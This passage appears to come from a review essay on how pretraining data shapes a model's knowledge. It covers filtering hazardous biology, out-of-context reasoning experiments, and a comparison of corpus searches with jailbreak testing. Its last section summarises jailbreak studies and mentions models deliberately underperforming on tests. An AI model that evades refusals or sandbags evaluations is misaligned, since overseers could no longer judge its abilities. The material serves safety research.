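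That small difference is the net result of larger losses and gains. The full model answered about 660 questions correctly, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong, or 40%. It also correctly answered roughly 160 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format, since deleting sentences about Warsaw makes the model less likely to choose it wrongly in questions about other capitals. They trained each model only once, so some of the losses and gains may be due to chance. The 400 or so questions that both models answered correctly could reflect sentences that the name matching missed, or good guesses.

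For the facts that the filtered model lost, the researchers then looked at the ten sentences with the highest K-FAC influence scores. Only 19% named both halves of the fact, and 66% named just one. Some of the sentences that named just one half were among those deleted, so they may well have contributed. But someone who read only the top-ranked sentences would often find no statement of the fact.

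An influence ranking is more useful for choosing which documents to remove in a deletion experiment. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes such an experiment on a behaviour instead of a fact. During one stage of post-training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had begun to comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the change with its activity on each of the 378,000 training examples. They removed the 30,000 examples that matched best and repeated that stage. Harmful responses fell by 63%, a larger drop than when they chose examples with a gradient method or a language model as judge. Scoring all the examples cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. However, models learn most of their facts in pretraining, which takes far more computation to repeat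 than a short post-training stage.

### Training without a whole topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with and without documents on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of a mid-training mix with more scientific papers and worked questions.

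The filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers experts had labelled as relevant. The strictest version deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. A milder version ran the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those it classed as harmless. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

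O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with harmless proxy questions from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

The original benchmark has a serious flaw, because a high score can come largely from test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the questions.

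O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions. The first, Robust MCQA, drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, and keeps the other 868. For the second, Verified Cloze, the researchers score each option separately. They calculate how probable the model finds it as an answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable option as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option.

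| Training data | Robust MCQA | Verified Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Keyword filter, with classifier review in mid-training | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On Verified Cloze, the model trained with the keyword filter scored 24.44%. This is indistinguishable from chance, since a guesser's score on 1,076 questions would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points. Models trained with two other combinations of the filters scored 25.74% and 25.19%. The models' general knowledge hardly changed.

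But the unfiltered model scored only 36% on the same test, so filtering could lower the score by only about 11 points before it reached chance. On Robust MCQA, the filtered models stayed well above chance. They may have ruled out wrong options with ordinary biology, used shortcuts that the correction had missed, or kept some of the knowledge. Shortcuts remained available on the 405 discarded questions, where the model trained with the keyword filter still scored 49%.

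Another experiment gives a reason to suspect shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology to the training data, expecting this to lower scores further. Scores rose on several tests instead, although false documents should not teach a model correct answers. They speculate that the documents made the model more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

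Filtering could also have lowered scores by removing practice with exam questions. To check this, the researchers gave an unfiltered model and a filtered one about 99,000 extra documents of multiple-choice practice, screened for the forbidden terms. Both models improved by about two points on Robust MCQA and the gap stayed at about ten points, so lack of practice explains little of the difference.

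### Absent knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model can score low on a test because it does not express knowledge it has. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that were trained on all the data and then put through circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Both kinds of model scored low on the initial tests.

The researchers then trained both kinds further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles chosen because it is unrelated to the topic. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores. The articles could hardly have taught them the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. The filtered models' scores didn't change, as expected if they had never learned the material.

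O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered topic. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This test is harder to interpret, because models can learn the knowledge anew from such papers as well as recover it. Slow recovery suggests that the models had little knowledge to recover. A failed attempt cannot prove that the knowledge was absent, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might draw out more.

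Their open-book test helps to rule out the possibility that filtering had left the models unable to understand biology questions. A language model wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers, and the filtered models performed well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. They evidently understood the questions and the technical text, so their poor results without such a passage reflect missing facts more than poor comprehension. Circuit breaking was the stronger safeguard in this test, because it impaired the models even when the prompt contained the answer.

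### Finer filters and active suppression

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text along with the target, and it can leave relevant fragments in documents that pass the filter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. In their medical experiment, described earlier, they instead filtered individual tokens. They either skipped these tokens when adjusting the weights, or skipped them and also replaced them with a placeholder.

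Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Token filtering could raise the loss on medical text by the same amount while harming performance on biology less. They calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models with far less computing: about 1/7,000 of what the model with token filtering and placeholders had used, and about 1/30 of what the model with document filtering had used. Both fractions shrank as the models got larger. These fractions measure only how well the models predict medical text, so the near-chance results on medical examinations are important supporting evidence.

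Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical 20% of a web corpus and went further by training the model against the most strongly medical of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made these documents less probable. They then measured how many tokens of medical research papers each finished model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

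| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering, then suppression after pretraining | DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

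At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and a stricter token filter for the largest models, which may explain part of the trend with size.

In the column for document filtering alone, a model with a billion parameters caught up after only 100,000 tokens, about 0.0005% of what it had trained on. This is surprising because O'Brien and colleagues report resistance over 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict medical prose quite quickly by picking up its style and vocabulary, while answering an expert's questions requires knowing particular facts. The models also differed in size and the filters in strictness, so neither number should be treated as a general measure of how long a model stays ignorant.

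DETER is also a less direct test of cause than plain filtering, because the suppressed model processed the medical documents and the training pushed it away from them. If it cannot answer a medical question, it may never have learned the answer, or the reverse steps may have damaged what it had learned from other text.

### The negative result from gpt-oss

OpenAI reported much less success with a larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining text for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving had mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models did about equally well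 on general tests. After both were trained further to stop them from refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

Halving a dataset is a weak test of what the documents contribute. If ten documents state a fact and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, the chance that all ten are removed is about 0.1%. Even a fact stated in only one document has just a 50% chance of being removed. Most of the knowledge could therefore have survived in the remaining half. The comparison also provides little evidence about OpenAI's harmful-content filter, because Wallace and colleagues identify the halving as the difference between the models.

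The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected biology scores, so this was not a matched experiment like *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often do not disclose how much data they filtered. They also suggest that filtering works better on an entire scientific domain than on a niche topic, which a model may be able to learn from neighbouring fields. A capable model like gpt-oss might also work out some answers by reasoning, and this comparison cannot distinguish those from answers it recalled.

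### From a topic to a single document

*Deep Ignorance* shows that the unfiltered model's performance depended on something in the deleted documents, about 35 million from pretraining plus others from mid-training. It doesn't show which documents mattered. Many were probably irrelevant, since the keyword filter was deliberately broad. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the documents on the target topic, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that topic.

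The deleted text also included much background science. A model trained without it might fail a question because no remaining document states the answer, or because the model lacks the background needed to work it out. The experiment therefore shows that the deleted text caused the knowledge, but not whether the unfiltered model had memorised its answers or generalised. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to delete only the documents that state an answer and keep the background science.

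Doing this for one document at full scale would be expensive. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, or roughly $39,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Goodfire assumed. A researcher would need several runs with the document and several without it to distinguish its effect from chance. Training one such model on each of 256 different subsets, the number that *STRIDE* used, would let a researcher study many documents at once, but would cost about $10 million.

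Smaller experiments can answer narrower questions. A researcher can plant documents about an invented fact in a small model's training data, vary how many there are, and measure when the model learns the fact. For a real fact, the researcher can delete every known statement of it from a small model's training data and compare the resulting model with one trained after random deletions. If the suspected source is in the post-training data, repeating only post-training without it may be affordable even for a large model, although the new model could still know the fact from pretraining.

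## Knowledge that no training document states

When a search finds no document that states a model's answer, the model may have generalised, or the search may have missed the source. Tests give better evidence of generalisation when the researcher knows what the training text contained.

In one such test, the researcher writes documents that together imply a conclusion without stating it, trains a model on them and then asks the model for the conclusion. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use a minimal version in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train a model on text that includes *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then ask whether *a* < *c*. If the symbols are new to the model, no other document can have supplied the answer.

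A deletion experiment can serve the same purpose for a real fact. If the retrained model still gives the answer, it may have derived the fact or learned it from a single paraphrase that the deletion missed. If it doesn't, it may only lack the background knowledge needed to derive the fact, as with *Deep Ignorance*.

A researcher can also ask the model about something that arose after the developer finalised the training data, such as a new competition problem. The solution cannot be in that data, although the solution to a very similar problem may be. The researcher needs to know when the last stage of training ended, because post-training text can be newer than pretraining text.

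An easier alternative to searching the training data is to ask a question so arbitrary that nobody is likely to have written it down. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined two separate facts. Combining them this way is out-of-context reasoning, in which the steps behind a conclusion appear neither in the prompt nor in the reply. Evans concedes that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or memorised the response.

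### Naming a city from its distances

The best-known planting experiment was motivated by the worry that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact but leave hints scattered across other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used harmless puzzles to test whether a model could piece such hints together during training.

In one experiment, researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One distance only puts the place somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second distance narrows it to two points at most, and a third usually leaves only one. No single document identified the place, but together they implied that it was Paris.

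The experiment covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 training examples for each. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so the model could not just name a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised. They asked the model to name the city, with no training examples in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. On average, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. When it had to choose between the local food and dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%.

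The other four puzzles followed the same plan. These are the GPT-3.5 results:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to work out | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a code-named city | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but probabilities usually leaned the right way |
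| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 code-named functions | The definition of each function | Right for most simple functions, unreliable for more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Which two of five functions they are | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

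The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Each training document contained only individual outcomes, and it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance at 90% confidence. The models rarely produced the right figure. But those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin, and Treutlein and colleagues could classify 22 of 24 models correctly from this difference.

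A model asked to define a function might sometimes answer "x + 14" by luck, whatever its training, so the researchers checked how often it gave the same definition for the other code names and counted only performance above that level. They also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, which did worse than the trained models on every task. This suggests that the trained models had inferred the answers during training, rather than recalling the examples and reasoning about them when asked.

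In the mixture task, however, the models predicted the outputs almost perfectly but usually could not identify the two functions that produced them. When models had to combine two functions they had inferred, they beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one after the other and 20% when adding or subtracting them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer unstated knowledge in this way where safety was at stake, because the reasoning required would be far more complex.

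No replication of the five tasks on a 2026 model appears to have been published by early December. The closest work is *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), in which Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The model almost never identified the city or the function with adapters on every layer, but with an adapter on a single well-chosen layer it often identified the function and had some success with the city. The result evidently depends on how the model is trained.

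Wang, Engels and colleagues also found that they could produce the effect by adding one learned list of numbers to the model's internal activity wherever the code name appeared. They suggest that the model already has a representation of a city such as Tokyo, and that training only links the code name to it. If so, the city experiment is a weaker precedent for censored knowledge than it first appears. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to infer that "City 50337" was another name for it, whereas a model trained without any mention of a dangerous technique would have no such representation to link to. The explanation is incomplete, since repeated training runs produced quite different lists of numbers for the same function.

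### Recognising a described chatbot

In the city experiment, the model generalised from examples to a rule. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tests whether a model can recognise an example of a rule that it has only seen described. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, for example that a lawn is wet because it rained.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained 300 questions and answers about each chatbot but no examples of its replies. The researchers then put a few replies in one chatbot's style into a conversation and asked the model its name and how it behaved.

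GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no earlier replies in the conversation, and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so the German text accounts for only part of the 84%. No training document linked a German reply to that name, so the model had to match the replies with a description from training. It failed to recognise the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to call itself Axolotl after replies full of vowels than with no replies. GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three.

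A second experiment put the clues in the training data instead of the conversation. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds, each on replies with more words beginning with vowels than the last. Earlier training on the chatbot descriptions made this behaviour easier to learn. A copy with that training reached 50% such words after four rounds, while a copy without it needed all seven. The first copy also called itself Axolotl more often for a while, but this faded in later rounds, perhaps because the new training overwrote the old.

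### Factual questions and calculations

Planting experiments show what a model can do with specially written documents. Two studies of ordinary training data examined which kinds of answer depend on documents that state the answer.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models' answers with word counts in their training data. They used the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile. From each test question and its answer they picked pairs of phrases with related meanings, and calculated

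expected probability = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question's phrase

For example, if "Space Needle" occurred 1,000 times in a corpus and appeared with "World's Fair" in 300 documents, the expected probability of "World's Fair" given "Space Needle" would be 0.3. The researchers then ranked the pairs by this figure and by the probability the model assigned to the answer phrase, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rankings put the pairs in the same order.

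For TriviaQA questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 at its strongest and rose with model size. For MMLU benchmark questions that mostly need stored knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but fell with model size. It was weaker for MMLU questions that need calculation or logic. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that models rely on memorisation for facts and on generalisation for reasoning.

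The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, although even for trivia a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in rank. The study defines generalisation as the opposite of correlation with the corpus, so a model that answered at random would count as generalising. This weakens the mathematics result, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. The lack of correlation shows that the models' outputs didn't follow the phrase counts, but it doesn't show that the models were reasoning.

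Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this weakness by choosing only reasoning tasks that their models could do at least 80% of the time. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The researchers used influence estimates to rank 5 million pretraining documents by how much each had affected each answer, then looked for the answer itself in the top 500.

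| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

Even in the 7.4%, different documents contained different steps of the calculation. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's factual score is lower because its questions were more obscure, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

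For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents among the 5 million that contained steps of the calculation but ranked outside the top 500. An exact search would have found "7 − 4 = 3" and might have led an auditor to call the step memorised, although the document containing it apparently had little influence.

Explanations of the method ranked much higher. Among the top 100 documents for the slope questions, the researchers found code or formulas for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern. These results are what one would expect if the models had learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers.

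There are two reasons for caution. First, the 5 million documents were a sample, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for sums this simple. Second, as Yu and colleagues pointed out, words that a model predicts with near certainty barely affect influence estimates. The digits in a worked calculation may be such words, in which case the ranking partly reflects the wording around them. But wording is unlikely to explain all of the shared pattern, because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show it.

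The more recent *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026) traced social and scientific reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. It found scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of the corpus supported which ability, so it combined the scores over larger groups of documents. The type of question can thus suggest where an answer probably came from, but it can't establish the source of a particular answer.

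### Memorising first and generalising later

A model can also memorise text before it learns what the text means. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relationships, such as mother and child. They trained models to recite each pair with a made-up symbol between the names, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Nothing in this text indicated that [X] stood for "mother".

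After 20 passes through the pairs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered ordinary questions about them correctly 36% of the time. The researchers then trained it for one pass on 50 of the 100 pairs in each relationship, this time using plain questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy rose to 76%. For the 50 pairs left out of this second stage, the average probability of the right name rose from 0.18 to 0.79. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

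More rote learning led to better generalisation. In a test with invented authors, a model answered 35% of reworded questions correctly after going through the pairs three times before the second stage, 89% after six passes and 98% after 20. Repeating a single pair eight times in the second stage was enough to reach about 75%.

This complicates any attempt to classify answers as memorised or generalised. Suppose the model correctly names Gene Finley's mother, although the two names appeared together only with [X]. The model memorised the names word for word, but no document states that one is the other's mother, so the answer is generalised by the definitions used here. The same could happen with a table whose column headings are code numbers explained in a different file. An auditor might dismiss the table as meaningless, but deleting it would remove the model's knowledge.

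Combining memorised facts was much harder. Wu and colleagues also trained the model on who somebody's mother was and, in separate documents, where she had studied. They then asked questions linking the person to the mother's place of study, which never appeared together in training. Accuracy was 14% without rote learning of the first fact, stayed there after 5, 10 and 15 passes, and reached 36% only after 20. The model was right 95% of the time when both facts were in the prompt, so its main difficulty was using facts stored in its weights.

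### Three hard cases

One way to test whether a model can work out an answer that no training document states is to ask for the sum of two unrelated numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly in all 128 attempts without writing out any steps. But the question had been public since January 2023 as the subject of a prediction market, so its answer may have appeared in their training data. Greenblatt therefore generated new sums of the same kind, of which Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%.

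The training data is unlikely to have stated most of those sums. Earlier evidence of this kind was less convincing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) cites work that attributed most, but not all, of the apparent success at joining facts to answers already in the corpus. Chains of facts are harder than sums because the model needs one answer before it can look up the next, as in "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Greenblatt found that accuracy on two-fact chains rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. The best single guess for each type of question would have been right less than 5% of the time. Gemini's score could be too high, because its reasoning cannot be switched off and some of it may have gone undetected.

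The sum 92 + 76 is generalised knowledge made of memorised parts. Removing a page that prints "92 + 76 = 168" would probably change nothing, because the model can add. Removing Euler's age would also achieve little if the dates of his birth and death remained. A developer would have to remove the age and both dates to be confident that the model could not give his age.

A model might give a recipe for lemon tart by combining one page on making a pastry case with another on making lemon curd. An auditor can trace the quantities to these pages, but neither mentions that the case should be baked before the curd goes in. The model may have learned this step from a recipe for custard tart, which uses the same method with a different filling, much as the slope questions drew on worked examples with other numbers.

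Deleting every recipe for lemon tart would therefore remove very little of what the model knows about making one. Deleting the page on lemon curd might remove the quantities if no other page gave them, but the model would probably still know the order of the steps unless the developer deleted tart recipes in general. An assistant that can write out its reasoning has an easier task because it can recall both pieces of information and then combine them. Most of the experiments described here don't allow written reasoning, so they probably understate what models do in ordinary use.

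The third case is a fact stated only in another language. Suppose only one page, in Danish, records the month workers finished the Space Needle, and a model gives that month in English. This is fact recall, since translation changes only the wording. An auditor who searched in English would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model had inferred the month. This mistake is realistic, because Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English factual questions in influential documents in Spanish or Portuguese. Wu and colleagues' models could answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese after a second stage of training that used only English questions.

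Translating is a general skill, so even here the model does more than repeat a document, but it can't translate a fact it never learned. Deleting the Danish page from the training data would remove the model's knowledge of the month. For someone deciding what to filter, that matters more than whether the answer is called memorised or generalised.

### Can harmless documents produce a hazardous ability?

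These cases become a safety problem if harmless pieces of information combine into something harmful. Casper and colleagues call this an open problem and ask when models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous text, how much text that takes, and how the answer changes with scale. They argue that the most relevant evidence would come from realistic changes to the training data of frontier models.

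There is some reason to expect models to acquire knowledge that no training document states. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred facts from scattered hints, and the larger model did so better. Models have since become much better at combining facts they learned separately. They can also gain general skills from text unrelated to the subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data, such as the output of simple algorithms, before the usual text, and found that they then learned language, code and mathematics better. A filter for hazardous topics would be unlikely to remove such data. The experiment shows that the data helped later learning, but it does not show that the data could replace documents about a subject.

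Narrow training can also have broad effects on behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as though it lived in that century. A filter would not flag any single bird name. But the model presumably knew about the 19th century already, so the training changed how it used that knowledge rather than giving it a new ability.

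The most direct counterevidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*. Its filtered models scored at about chance on the stricter proxy test, even though their training data still contained plenty of ordinary biology. They should have scored higher if they could reconstruct the missing answers from that material. However, the models were small and were not given the chance to reason in writing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example would need more extensive filtering.

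Many facts cannot be deduced. Nobody could work out the year the Beinecke Library opened from general knowledge about libraries, and the studies of factual questions suggest that models too depend on documents for such details. A hazardous ability that relies on obscure measurements should therefore be easier to remove by filtering training data than one that consists mainly of applying general methods. Computer security is a difficult case because much the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders, so the documents that confer the hazardous ability may be ones that a developer wants to keep. Casper and colleagues list computer security among the areas where the effect of filtering is unknown.

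Part of the disagreement comes from using "capability" to mean both knowing the steps of a procedure and being able to carry them out. A model can recite a recipe for sourdough bread, and a search may well find every step in the corpus. A beginner who follows it can still get a flat loaf, because recipes seldom explain how the dough should feel or what to change in a cold kitchen. A question that asks for the steps tests only whether the model can recite them, so it may overstate what a novice could achieve with the model's help if the hard part is manual skill.

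Such a question can also understate the danger. A model that lacks one step but is good at diagnosing failures could look the step up and help a novice recover from mistakes. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on the open-book test, but using a passage to answer a question is much easier than guiding someone through a long project. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their field on the web. They say the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test in large ones.

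The gap is smaller for work done entirely in text, such as programming, where writing a correct program is the task itself. Even there, a model can do something without being able to explain it. In the mixture task, GPT-3.5 applied both functions almost perfectly but usually could not identify them, so testing only its descriptions of what it had learned would have missed most of its ability.

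## Training data evidence compared with jailbreak tests

To judge whether a model would give out sensitive content, developers and outside testers mostly try to make it do so. A search of the training corpus shows instead whether the model had the content to learn from. The argument for adding the search to the tests has three premises:

1. The result of a jailbreak test depends on what the model knows, how firmly it refuses and how skilled the tester is.
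2. A failed test therefore does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, and a successful one does not show that its answer is correct.
3. A corpus search bears on the knowledge alone. Refusals cannot change its result, and neither can a model that deliberately underperforms in tests.

A model's score on a jailbreak test depends on both what it knows and how often the tester gets past its refusals, so models with very different knowledge can score the same. Suppose model A knows the answers to 90% of a set of sensitive questions, but a tester gets past its refusals only 10% of the time. Model B knows 10% of the answers, and the tester gets past its refusals 90% of the time. If knowledge and refusal are independent, both models answer 9% of the questions correctly. A better tester could eventually get ten times as many correct answers from model A, but hardly any more from model B.

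### What a failed test leaves open

The result of a jailbreak test can depend on the tester's skill, time and money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. The effort needed varied widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes models for which the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A tester who stopped after an hour would have jailbroken the earlier models but reported that the later ones were safe.

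Resistance to jailbreaks is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This difference is not evidence that Fable 5 knows less chemistry than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

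Chance in training also affects jailbreak results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 one-billion-parameter models. Other researchers had pretrained three on each of 25 corpora, changing only the random seed between the three. The team ran the same safety training on each model with two further seeds, producing 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse across 3,212 harmful prompts.

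| What two models shared | Correlation between the prompts that broke them |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models pretrained separately on the same corpus had the same most effective attack in only 27% of pairs. A list of the prompts that broke a model therefore mostly reflects one training run. How often a model broke depended more on the data. The choice of corpus explained 49% of the variance, although the margin of error was wide (12% to 70%). The researchers counted missing refusals and did not check whether the answers were right, so this result does not show that the corpora differed in hazardous knowledge. The study also used only very small models.

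Two models that refuse harmful requests equally often can have different training histories. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 1,000 harmful examples, then gave both versions the same safety training. Both almost never complied with harmful requests in a standard test. The researchers then converted the models' internal activity into lists of the 20 most likely words and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The version trained on harmful examples produced more of these words. When the researchers trained both versions on harmful examples after the safety training, that version also lost its refusals faster at first.

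The difference in the word lists was small, averaging about 0.1 words per list for the model with the largest difference, and a word like "phishing" gives far less detail than a working procedure. But the jailbreak test had not detected the difference, and anyone who read the training data would have found the 1,000 examples.

### What a successful test leaves open

When a tester does get an answer, it may be wrong, and checking it can take an expert. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, got past those refusals with eight published methods, and compared the accuracy of the resulting answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

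tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the answers obtained) / original accuracy

The calculation leaves out questions the model still refused, so it measures answer quality separately from refusal strength.

The jailbreak tax, the relative loss of accuracy when a model is jailbroken, reached 92% on mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school problems, but it solved only about 8% under one method, a tax of 91%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy. A method's success at getting past refusals did not predict its tax, so a tester could not tell from the success rate whether the answers were accurate. Accuracy also fell when methods bypassed a commercial model's own safety training. Some got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

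Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Accuracy fell least on questions that mainly need recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP (the benchmark of harmless proxy questions used in *Deep Ignorance*) and 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

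Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different attacks and generations of models. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best score for each attack. This makes the loss of capability look smaller but is closer to what a determined attacker would do. They advise developers not to count on such a loss when arguing that a model is safe.

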